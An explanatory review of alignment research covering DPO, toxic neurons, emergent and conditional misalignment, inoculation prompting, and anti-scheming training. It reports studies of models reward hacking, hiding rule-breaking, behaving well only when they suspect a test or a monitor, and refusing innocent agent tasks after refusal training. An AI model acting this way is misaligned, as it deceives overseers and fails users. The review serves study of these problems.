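DPO can even lower the average quality of a model's answers. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes DPO as misspecified because the policies it can choose from may not include the one that fits people's preferences. In the paper's small example, three answers have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. When 50 of the 60 comparisons were between the two worse answers, DPO made the best answer the least likely, at 21%, and the average reward fell below its starting level. With ten comparisons of each pair, the best answer reached 48% and the average reward rose, although the worst answer was still more likely than the middle one. People's preferences were the same in both cases, so the failure came from how often they compared each pair.

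### Preferred answers that become less likely

Rafailov and colleagues described a direct preference optimization (DPO) update as raising the likelihood of the preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one. But several groups noticed that both likelihoods often fall. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that it can make a model less safe.

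In the simplest experiments, models replied to a statement with one word. Training the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from as high as 85% to 1%, while "Yes" became much more likely. This displacement of probability isn't always harmful. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but much of it moved to variants of the same word, such as lowercase "yes".

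The reason is that one set of parameters produces both answers. Let *g*₊ and *g*₋ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. A DPO step moves the parameters in the direction *g*₊ − *g*₋, so a small step changes the preferred answer's log-probability in proportion to

‖*g*₊‖² − *g*₊ · *g*₋

If the gradients for the preferred and rejected answers point the same way and have lengths 1 and 2, the preferred answer's log-probability changes by 1 − 2 = −1 and the rejected answer's by 2 − 4 = −2. The gap between them widens, but both answers become less likely. This is most likely to happen when the answers are similar. Subtracting one gradient from the other also removes much of what the answers have in common. For "No" and "Never", that is their negative meaning, so the update may favour a word with the opposite meaning.

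The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse unsafe requests. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of such requests, down from 74.4%. The model already refused fairly often, so in more than 70% of the training pairs both answers were refusals. In effect, the model was learning to prefer one refusal to another. Both refusals became less likely, and the lost probability went to answers that complied.

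To test this explanation, the researchers scored each pair by the similarity of the model's internal activations on the two answers. When they trained models on equal-sized sets of pairs with different scores, the preferred answers lost more probability the more similar the activations were within each pair. Similarity in wording did not predict this drop. Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the least similar activations made refusals more common instead of less.

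The usual explanation of preference training thus conflicts with two findings, that trained models often rank pairs of answers wrongly and that training often makes the preferred answer less likely. Preference training still improves models in many cases, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge, so some other change must produce much of the benefit. Researchers have looked inside the network for the change that produces one of these benefits, less toxic text.

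### The toxic neurons

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a language model with 355 million parameters. Each neuron in a transformer has a fixed list of numbers, its value vector, which is multiplied by the neuron's activation and added to the activations that later layers read. Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognize toxic comments from the model's activations, which gave them a direction for toxicity. They searched for neurons whose value vectors pointed the same way. Several of these neurons made swear words and insults more likely.

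Lee and colleagues used DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations to reduce a model's automatic toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The training hardly changed the value vectors that promote toxic text, but the neurons that write those vectors became less active, because small changes across many earlier neurons had shifted the activations away from the region that triggers them. When the researchers made seven of these toxic neurons ten times more sensitive to their inputs, the score went back up to 0.458.

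The last experiment shows only that a strong push on seven neurons is enough to make the model toxic again. It doesn't confirm this account of how DPO reduced toxicity, because DPO could have worked mainly by other means that the push overpowered.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024, revised 2025), Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested the account by activation patching, which means running a network with chosen activations overwritten by values recorded elsewhere, then seeing how the output changes. They took each model as it was before DPO and changed only its toxic neurons, setting them to their average activations after DPO. If quieter toxic neurons were the whole explanation, toxicity should have fallen as far as it does with DPO.

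| Toxicity score | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Four groups of neurons patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Activations edited without DPO | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |

Patching the toxic neurons reproduced 24% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2 medium, the model that Lee and colleagues had studied, and only about 2.5% in Gemma. The older explanation thus accounts for only part of the effect in the original model and almost none of it in some other models. Yang and colleagues are slightly unfair when they describe that explanation as crediting the toxic neurons alone. Lee and colleagues had already found that the change was spread over many neurons, but they wrongly assumed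 that it worked mainly by quieting the toxic ones.

The revised account divides neurons into four groups, according to whether their value vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations are positive or negative. After DPO, neurons pointing towards toxicity become less active, and those pointing away from it become more active. Each shift is small, but their combined effect is large. Patching all four groups recovered between 85% and 121% of DPO's reduction in toxicity.

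That result is less impressive than it sounds. The four groups contain about half of the neurons in these layers, and Yang and colleagues chose them because DPO had lowered their contribution to toxicity. DPO raised the contribution of the other half, which probably explains how patching beat DPO in two of the models.

The last row of the table is better evidence. Yang and colleagues took a model that had not been trained with DPO and changed activations by about 1% in just over half its neurons. They chose the direction of each change from the neuron's value vector and the sign of its activation, without using any measurements from a DPO-trained model. The edited models were at least as non-toxic as those trained with DPO, but their continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals slightly less well.

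Reproducing an effect is a stricter test of an explanation than finding neurons associated with the effect. Many neurons change when a model's behaviour changes, so researchers who look for neurons related to toxicity will find some whether or not they matter much. An attempt to reproduce the effect can fail, and one that changed only the toxic neurons would have failed here. Reproducing the effect with small shifts succeeded, but as with any substitution test, this doesn't show that DPO works only through those shifts.

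All this evidence concerns one behaviour in models with at most 8 billion parameters, and it relies on another network to classify short passages as toxic. Toxicity may also correspond to more than one direction. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2 medium, the same neuron could point towards toxicity along one and away from it along another, and the four groups were no longer clear.

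### Feedback from a stronger model

Collecting human comparisons is expensive, so developers often have a language model choose the better answer instead, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model being trained learns to imitate a teacher's answers. The feedback stage often improves the model greatly, which seems to show that learning from preferences is valuable.

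Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that the answers for the imitation stage tended to come from GPT-3.5, while the feedback in the next stage came from the stronger GPT-4. Adding GPT-4's feedback (through DPO) to a model trained on GPT-3.5's answers raised its win rate by more than 10 percentage points in many cases. But training the model only to imitate GPT-4's answers to the same questions worked as well or better for every base model tested. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the feedback, the feedback stage added little or nothing.

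Most of the improvement therefore came from the gap between the two models, because the feedback made up for a weak teacher. The comparison also favored feedback, since the model that gave the feedback judged the results. Sharma and colleagues warn against drawing the same conclusion about human feedback. People asked to write thousands of answers may write short or careless ones yet still recognize better ones, so their comparisons can contain information that their own answers lack.

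A stronger critic isn't always necessary either. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) reports that feedback from a model with 125 million parameters matched or beat human feedback for training models with up to 13 billion. In some cases it also beat feedback from GPT-4. These results don't contradict those of Sharma and colleagues, who compared feedback with imitation rather than with other feedback, but they are evidence against the general claim that AI feedback works by passing on a stronger model's abilities.

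### Whether the change is superficial

If preference training doesn't teach a model to rank answers as people do, it may teach something shallower. According to the superficial-alignment hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and post-training mostly changes which of them it displays. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) raise this as a safety concern in *Beyond Safe Data*, warning that training at this stage may change a model's behaviour "without substantially altering its underlying capabilities". Some models improved when trained with random rewards, which fits this view because they seemed to draw on what they had already learned.

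Researchers have repeatedly found that unusual prompts or a little further training can make models comply with requests they had learned to refuse. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this happens partly because the training signal weakens over the course of an answer, so safety training mostly affects the opening words.

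In the toxicity experiments, DPO left the toxic value vectors almost unchanged. This is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the training objective penalizes moving away from the reference model, so small changes are to be expected whatever the model learns. Small changes can also be spread across the network. Yang and colleagues found shifts in all the neurons they examined, and still concluded that DPO only thinly masks harmful abilities. "Superficial" can thus mean that a change is small, that it affects few parts of the network, or that it is easy to reverse, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

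Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, provide evidence both for and against the hypothesis. Later training could reverse a model's earlier safety training, as the hypothesis would suggest. But when they repeated the safety training, the model relearned the behaviour much faster than it had learned it the first time. The first round had a lasting effect on the model, even where its visible behaviour had largely reverted.

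Safety training may change a model's outputs without fully changing its internals. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats this idea as a set of hypotheses about particular models and interventions, not a settled explanation. The toxic neurons in GPT-2 medium give good reason for this caution. Activating seven of them strongly enough could undo the effect of DPO, yet suppressing 256 of them reproduced less than a quarter of that effect. A small circuit that can restore a behaviour may therefore have played only a minor part in how training removed it.

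## Inoculation prompting and other training meant to remove bad behaviour

Models often learn something bad along with something useful from their training data, and the bad behaviour can spread far beyond the task in the data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment.

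Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance, and after reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. They also found a direction in GPT-4o's activations that they call a toxic persona. Adding this direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed such answers.

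Researchers have proposed three simple remedies. Developers can mix the bad data with benign data or train on benign data afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that 200 benign examples were enough to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused, at least on their tests. The third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds to the training examples an instruction that requests or permits the bad behaviour. The behaviour should not appear when developers leave the instruction out after training.

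### Why asking for bad behaviour might prevent it

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, illustrate the method with a harmless example. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals, and it learned both habits. They then repeated the training, adding the system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the conversation) "You always speak in Spanish" to every example. When tested without that prompt, the new model answered in English but still often used capitals.

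Their explanation is that training changes a model less when the data surprise it less. Suppose a model gives a certain insecure answer with probability 1% under an ordinary prompt and 50% under a prompt that asks for insecure code. The loss on that answer is minus the logarithm of its probability, so it is 4.6 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Training under the ordinary prompt can reduce the loss a great deal by making the model more inclined to write insecure code everywhere. Under the other prompt, there is much less to gain. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses the same idea in terms of rewards. The prompt reduces the reward for an answer *y* to question *x* by

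*β* [log *π*₀(*y* | *x*, with the prompt) − log *π*₀(*y* | *x*, without it)]

where *π*₀ is the model before training and *β* sets the scale. With *β* = 1, the reduction in the example is log 50, or 3.9, which is the difference between the two losses. The mediator in this account is the pressure to adopt the behaviour generally.

Tan and colleagues have good evidence that the meaning of the prompt matters. Telling the model that its code often contains subtle errors prevented most emergent misalignment from insecure code, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention errors had no such effect. In another experiment, they taught a small model to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. Putting "You are Bob" before each example suppressed the Spanish about as well as a direct instruction to speak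 Spanish, although "You are Alice" was less effective against capitals. The names could have this effect only because the model had already learned to associate them with these behaviours.

These experiments don't settle what happens to the behaviour in an inoculated model. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring back broad misalignment in such a model, and they suggest that inoculated models may learn to show the behaviour only when something in the context triggers it.

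Nevan Wichers and colleagues developed the method in parallel, in a project under Anthropic's fellowship programme. In a discussion of the post *Inoculation prompting*, one project member says the original theory was that the prompt would make cheating count as following instructions, so the model would stay obedient. The same person now thinks the prompt works by making the model behave worse than the training data, so that training does not strengthen a cheating persona.

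In Anthropic's experiments with reinforcement learning, telling models that reward hacking was acceptable reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task, for example by making a program's tests pass when the program is wrong. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has since begun to use inoculation prompting in the production training of its Claude models. It did so before researchers had settled this question.

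### Misalignment that waits for a cue

Dubiński and colleagues tested all three remedies with ordinary questions and with questions that resembled the bad training data. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes that were harmless except for the fish dishes, 20% of the total, which contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about a fishing trip instead. The researchers call this conditional misalignment, bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the bad training data or its context.

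| Training | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisoned fish recipes (GPT-4o) | The sea or fishing | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% benign chat (GPT-4o) | Answer formatted as code | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% benign chat (GPT-4o) | Answer formatted as code | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign chats (GPT-4o) | Answer formatted as code | near 0% | 0.41% |
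| Insecure code that users request for teaching (GPT-4.1) | A question framed as class material | near 0% | 7.1% |

The misalignment was still broad when it returned. A system prompt that only asked for the answer as a Python string led to harmful advice and extreme opinions on subjects unrelated to code.

The remedies differed greatly in how much misalignment they left. Benign training afterwards left very little in GPT-4o. In a more realistic case, Anthropic gave ordinary chat-based safety training to models that had learned reward hacking. Misalignment disappeared in chat, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models carried out tasks on their own.

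Dubiński and colleagues used inoculation prompting by training GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained model gave misaligned answers when it was given that prompt again, as one would expect from the prompt's wording. But it also gave misaligned answers to prompts asking it to be truth-seeking, which did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code.

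Another dataset mixed 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format, with about 3,000 ordinary ones. When asked for their name in that format, models trained on this data called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this in most runs. When the researchers restored the prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100%, and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often triggered the persona. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, because only prompts very similar to it brought the persona back.

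These models imitated answers they had not written themselves. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, which is called on-policy training. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this by having GPT-4.1 write false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt and then training it on them. When they restored the prompt, 11.6% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Related and opposite prompts no longer produced any misaligned answers. But on-policy data did not help every model they tried.

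Anthropic's models also write out their reasoning during training, and this reasoning might explain away the bad behaviour just as the prompt does. To test this, Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on another model's false answers. With the inoculation prompt restored, 18.4% of DeepSeek's answers were misaligned when the other model had not reasoned before answering. The rate was 3.1% when the other model had reasoned first and the training data included its reasoning, and 6.3% when the researchers deleted that reasoning and kept only the final answers. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore didn't require the reasoning to be in the training data, though the answers written with and without reasoning may have differed in other ways.

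The remedies usually lower the rate of bad behaviour even when a cue is present, and Dubiński and colleagues don't advise against them. They warn that tests can miss the behaviour if they don't include the cue, which a developer who doesn't know what was wrong with the training data is unlikely to guess. In the original work on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% when prompts suggested coding.

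### Prevention or dependence on context

There are two explanations of inoculation's success on ordinary tests. One is general prevention, in which the prompt removes the pressure to learn the bad behaviour as a general habit. The other is that the model learns everything in the training data as something to do when the prompt is present, and tests without the prompt miss it. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, point out that any fixed phrase could have this second effect. The explanations predict different results:

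| Test | General prevention | Dependence on context |
|---|---|---|
| Train with a fixed but irrelevant prompt | No protection | Some protection |
| Check a good habit that the same data teach | Learned as usual | Weakened too |
| Reword the inoculation prompt in thousands of ways | Protection remains | Protection weakens |
| Restore the prompt after training | About what the original model does with it | Much more bad behaviour |

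Riché and Warncke ran such tests on fairly small models. When the training data were insecure code, one irrelevant prompt significantly reduced emergent misalignment, and rewording the inoculation prompt removed its protection. When they trained models to answer playfully and in French, a fixed prompt meant to suppress only the playfulness also suppressed the French. Rewording the prompt restored most of the French and only slightly increased the playfulness. They conclude that dependence on context explains part of the published effect in at least some cases, but they could not determine how much. They usually ran each condition only once, and the rewording test is ambiguous because some of the new wordings may be less effective at eliciting the behaviour.

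Other results support the prevention explanation. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less in three models with 6.9 billion parameters. Prompts that requested the bad trait protected better than placebo prompts, and some of the protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present at test time. If the model had only tied the behaviour to the prompt, restoring the prompt should have removed the protection.

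The two explanations also overlap. Riché and Warncke suggest that a model may quickly learn to link the bad behaviour to the prompt, which removes the need to learn the behaviour more generally. If so, the prompt would prevent general bad behaviour by making it depend on context, and some triggers would be hard to avoid.

### Replacing the prompt

If the prompt works by supplying the bad behaviour during training, something else that supplies it should work too. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inoculation Adapters* with adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers can attach to a model and later remove. They trained one adapter to produce the unwanted trait and froze it. They then trained a second adapter, with the first attached, on data showing both the unwanted trait and a useful one, and discarded the first adapter afterwards.

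Across nine tasks, this method suppressed the unwanted trait more on average than inoculation prompting did. A frozen adapter with random weights gave no protection, so attaching an arbitrary adapter isn't enough. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait gave some protection but also weakened the useful trait, as expected from dependence on context. The method could also block abilities that no prompt could bring out, such as writing in a cipher the model had never learned.

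Riché and colleagues then looked for surprising triggers in three tasks where inoculation prompting had left them, and found none added by the basic adapter method. An automated search also found none, though it could have missed some. However, the model learns less of the useful trait with this method. Two variants that kept more of the trait also brought back some triggers, and the estimates of the average benefit are uncertain.

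O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, replaced the prompt's ordinary words with an invented token, which should have no accidental connections to other prompts. They first trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents saying that AI systems may behave badly in a special mode marked by the token, then trained it to give risky advice in that mode. Outside that mode, the model gave misaligned answers to 21% of questions like those in training and 17% of other questions. The rates were 49% and 41% for a model trained with the same system prompt but without the documents.

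This comparison is good evidence that an unfamiliar phrase does little unless the model has learned what it means. But the invented token did not eliminate triggers, because prompts resembling those used in training still increased misalignment. It also did no better than inoculation prompting with 64 wordings, and the results did not replicate reliably in smaller and larger models.

Another proposed repair is to inoculate less of the data. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) uses the inoculation prompt only on examples that mix good and bad behaviour, and trains on a small set of clean examples under ordinary prompts. The clean examples show the model how to behave when nobody asks for anything bad, and are meant to narrow the range of triggers for bad behaviour and preserve good traits. Examples of the right behaviour may be necessary anyway, since *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*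 reports that inoculating a model against agreeing with false claims rarely taught it to correct them.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, asked why some prompts are triggers and others aren't. Their inoculated 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt. For a range of other prompts, they compared the model's activations just before answering with its activations during the inoculated training. The similarity between the two had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for similarity in the wording or meaning of the prompts. In a second experiment, on writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24.

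A developer could use this measure to look for dangerous prompts that a keyword search would miss. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish that the similar activations cause the behaviour. To test that, a developer could give the model a triggering prompt, shift its activations away from those of the inoculated training, and check whether the bad behaviour still returned.

### Teaching the principle in advance

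Inoculation prompts work only on training that the developer controls. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to give a model the same protection in advance. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 invented documents saying that reward hacking is acceptable because it helps developers find weaknesses. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that cheating earned a reward.

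The documents seemed to work. The model spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended this view in debate and approved of its own cheating. Yet it became more misaligned after learning to cheat than models that had never seen the documents. On a combined score, its runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and theirs from 0.25 to 0.36. An ordinary inoculation prompt kept misalignment close to the level of models that never cheated. (Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in a similar experiment on other models.)

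This failed substitution is evidence against the explanation that inoculation works because the model comes to believe that cheating is acceptable. But the documents may have changed what the model said without changing the belief that matters. Jose and Stastny lean towards this view, and suggest that pretraining had linked cheating with bad character too firmly for the documents to undo. In a control experiment, they used documents to create a new link between reward hacking and judging actions by their consequences. Models that later learned to cheat reasoned this way more often about ethical questions.

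Laboratories face the same problem when they train models on written principles, as Anthropic does with the constitution for Claude it published in January 2026. One explanation for why such training should generalize is that documents teach a model which traits belong together, so a few later examples of one trait make it show the others too. Chloe Li and colleagues (2026) found support for this with an arbitrary pair of traits. After a model had read documents linking certain cheese preferences to pro-American values, training it on one made it more likely to show the other. Like the control experiment on ethical reasoning, this experiment created a link where the model had none.

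Two other tests from 2026 that Jose and Stastny describe were less encouraging. Tomek Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that training on documents about well-behaved AI improved scores on tests that resembled the documents, but the gains often disappeared in more realistic tests or after further training in reasoning. Mohammad Khursheed and colleagues compared training on conversations that follow a constitution with the same training plus documents. Adding the documents did not improve alignment and left more conditional misalignment. These experiments show that a model's ability to state and defend a principle is weak evidence that the principle will guide what it learns next. They used far less text than a laboratory might, so they don't show that training on principles fails at full scale.

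### Training against covert misbehaviour

In September 2025, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, with colleagues there and at OpenAI, reported on training meant to stop scheming, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding relevant information. The models learned to reason about written principles against scheming before acting, and they then took far fewer covert actions in tests. The stated explanation is that the principles guide the models' decisions. But the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and a model that behaves well only because it suspects a test might not behave well in ordinary use.

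Schoen and colleagues investigated this with counterfactual tests, which compare what a model does when its reasoning treats the situation as a test and when it doesn't. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning about being tested made covert actions less frequent, so part of the measured improvement may come from models recognizing tests. As a hypothetical example, suppose training reduces covert actions from 10% to 1%, but the rate is 4% when researchers keep the idea of a test out of the reasoning. Three of the nine percentage points of improvement would then depend on that idea.

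Later evidence is mixed. According to the same review, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) compared open models' answers with and without such reasoning and found little difference on standard tests. But Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that the reasoning made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety test. The effect may therefore depend on the model and on what the test measures.

A model's written reasoning also does not always show what the model has recognized. In another study in the review, training on documents about how researchers design tests made models score as safer, although the models never mentioned being tested. Removing such remarks from their reasoning would therefore not have revealed the effect.

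*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, March 2026) widened the question beyond tests. The version OpenAI published counts a model as metagaming if, for instance, it follows instructions because a monitor might catch violations. A model can do this without thinking it is in a test, so convincing it that a situation is real would not remove the problem.

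Some of this reasoning comes from training. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that remarks about being tested were rare in the base model, became common with supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply with DPO and rose again with RLVR. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed some parts of training that had accidentally encouraged such remarks in other recent models, but *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* notes that Opus 4.5 still made them about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

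## Why a wrong mechanism matters more for safety techniques than for capability techniques

The wrong explanation of batch normalization did its users little harm. But developers who train a model not to scheme care most about what it will do when nobody is checking. They have few results from such situations, so much of their confidence has to come from the stated mechanism. A wrong mechanism may therefore do more harm in a safety technique than in a capability technique.

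A capability technique is meant to make a model better at tasks, and a safety technique is meant to keep it from doing harm. One technique can serve both purposes. Developers use preference training to make answers more helpful and also to make models refuse dangerous requests. Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting, and Monte Carlo dropout later used it to flag unfamiliar inputs. Soares (2023), in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, expects a wide overlap, since anyone who understands a model well enough to direct it properly will probably also see how to make it more capable.

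### The argument

1. Developers usually test a capability technique on something close to what it is meant to improve.
2. A safety technique has to work in conditions that tests sample poorly, such as rare events, deliberate attacks, new situations and more capable models.
3. Outside the tested conditions, confidence in a technique rests on a belief about how it works.
4. A safety failure can go unseen, cost a great deal or be impossible to reverse.

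If all this is true, being wrong about why a technique works does more harm with a safety technique than with a capability technique, because people rely more heavily on the false belief and discover the error later.

Soares makes a strong version of this argument about AI systems powerful enough to overpower humanity. Suppose a country is considering Bob as dictator and tests him first as mock dictator of a town. His good behaviour there is weak evidence of how he would rule the country, because the townspeople can still remove him, and having an army would completely change his options. Developers could try to recreate in a laboratory the state of mind an AI would have with real power, but they would need a theory of the AI's thinking to know whether they had succeeded. Soares concludes that this theory would have to be right on the first attempt that mattered.

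### Two methods with the same score

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of the questions in a safety test, and two training methods each reduce this to 0.1%. The first method changes the model's aims so that it no longer tries to help with harmful requests. The second teaches the model to recognize test questions and answer them harmlessly. The model fails to recognize 1% of them and still answers 10% of those harmfully, which gives the 0.1%. On similar requests in ordinary use, the first model still gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time, but the second gives them 10% of the time.

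Asking more questions of the same kind cannot distinguish the methods, because both would produce the same results. Someone who considers them equally likely before a million such test questions should still do so afterwards.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, make the general point that two networks can perform equally well on their training data, compute their answers in different ways and therefore behave differently on new inputs. They use a result from Bayesian statistics to show how learning could favour the wrong network. Let *u* be the solution that recognizes tests and *v* the intended one. After *n* training examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of *u* is approximately

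*n*(*ℓ*ᵥ − *ℓ*ᵤ) + (*λ*ᵥ − *λ*ᵤ) log *n*

where *ℓ* is a solution's average loss and *λ* measures its complexity. If the losses are equal, the first term is zero and the odds favour the simpler solution more strongly as examples accumulate. A simple solution can stay ahead for a long time even with a slightly higher loss. If its loss is 0.001 higher and its complexity 10 lower, the odds favour it up to about 117,000 examples. Gradient descent need not follow this formula, though, and nobody has established that recognizing tests is simpler than having harmless aims.

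A sample of ordinary conversations would quickly distinguish the two methods. If the model has only learned to recognize tests, the chance that 100 comparable requests produce no harmful answer is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If its aims have changed, the chance is about 90%. But this works only if the model can't detect the sampling and reviewers can recognize harm. A model that misbehaved in one conversation in a million would also almost certainly pass.

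Developers could instead remove the signs that mark a question as a test. If harmful answers then became more common, developers would know that the model had relied on those signs. An unchanged rate would be harder to interpret, because the model might be using a sign they had missed. A blocking test would suppress the model's recognition of tests inside the network. If this succeeded on half the questions, the rate of harmful answers would rise to about 5% for the model that recognizes tests and stay at 0.1% for the other model. Researchers would have to find the relevant activations and change them without damaging anything else.

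A developer could in principle collect all this evidence, but one who looks only at the two scores has no reason to. Soares fears that regulators will face the same difficulty on a larger scale, with every company presenting some reassuring result and nobody able to tell real solutions from false ones.

### Capability methods fail in new settings too

The argument may exaggerate how well developers test capability techniques. Dropout did not suit single-epoch pretraining, and majority-vote rewards often did not improve models outside the Qwen family. The original tests of these methods also covered a narrow range of conditions.

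When a capability technique fails, the failure usually shows up in a metric that developers already track. If dropout raises a language model's loss on held-out text, they can turn it off, having wasted only some computing time. This check works only if the metric is reliable, and Qwen's MATH-500 score was unreliable because of contamination.

The advantage also applies only to a capability technique's intended effect. A programming score, for example, would not have revealed the wider misalignment of models that learned to cheat on programming problems. For side effects like this, a capability technique needs the same scrutiny as a safety technique.

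### Evidence from use and from smaller models

Once a chatbot is in use, its developers constantly get evidence from the many users who try to make it break its rules, some of whom publish their successes. Developers can also try a safety method on small models before using it on large ones. A commenter on *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* draws a similar lesson from the Wright brothers, who learned to control an aircraft once their gliders flew well enough to work on the problem. On this view, people make a technology safe by gaining experience with working versions of it, and it is a mistake to demand a theory first.

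Developers have less need to know why a safety technique works when failures are frequent and easy to see. If a chatbot insults one user in a thousand, its developers will soon notice, and they can check whether a change has helped without knowing what caused the insults. But results from one system may not carry over to the next. If a small model can't distinguish a test from ordinary use, experiments on it can't show how training will affect a larger model that can.

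A safety technique can fail when the task changes, even if the model is no larger. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, examine the use of refusal training designed for chat on agents, models that act on a user's behalf by sending messages, moving money or deleting records. In chat, the harm is in the text of the answer, so a model can learn which texts to withhold. Whether an action is harmful often depends on what the user has authorized, and the text the model reads may not include this. Li and Zhao argue that the model therefore learns the surface patterns of dangerous requests. It can then refuse innocent tasks, carry out harmful requests that lack the usual wording, and end up less safe than before the training.

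Li and Zhao base their argument on three earlier studies, but their further claim that training can never make an agent's actions safe goes well beyond those studies. Still, a developer who believed that refusal training teaches a model to recognize harmful intentions would have expected it to work for agents too. Conditional misalignment is another reason not to rely on ordinary tests.

### Extrapolation without the right theory

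Developers may not need to know why a technique works if they can test it on enough cases from the same source as the ones it will face later. If *n* randomly chosen cases produce no failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so 3,000 cases without a failure support an upper limit of 0.1%. This calculation assumes nothing about how the technique works, but the limit no longer applies if attackers choose the future cases.

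Testing a method under widely varied conditions makes it easier to predict whether it will work in a new case. If it has worked in 50 languages, it will probably work in the next one, whatever its mechanism. Someone still has to judge that the next language resembles the first 50 in the ways that matter, and that a model with ten times the capability may not resemble the models already tested. That judgement requires some idea of what the method depends on, though much less than a full explanation.

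A false theory can also be a good guide. Soares uses Newtonian mechanics as a warning, since it passed a vast number of tests and would still misdirect a spacecraft travelling at close to the speed of light. But it is very accurate at lower speeds. A satellite in low orbit moves at nearly 8 kilometres per second, where Newton's formula for momentum is wrong by only about three parts in ten billion. At half the speed of light, the true momentum is 15% higher than the formula gives. Soares accepts that Newtonian mechanics is good enough for putting a satellite into orbit. Engineers can rely on it safely because they know where it breaks down. Before relativity, the only signs of its limits would have been small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury.

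Explanations of alignment methods have no record of exact predictions comparable to Newton's, so this example offers their proponents little reassurance. No one knows the limits within which these explanations are reliable, either.

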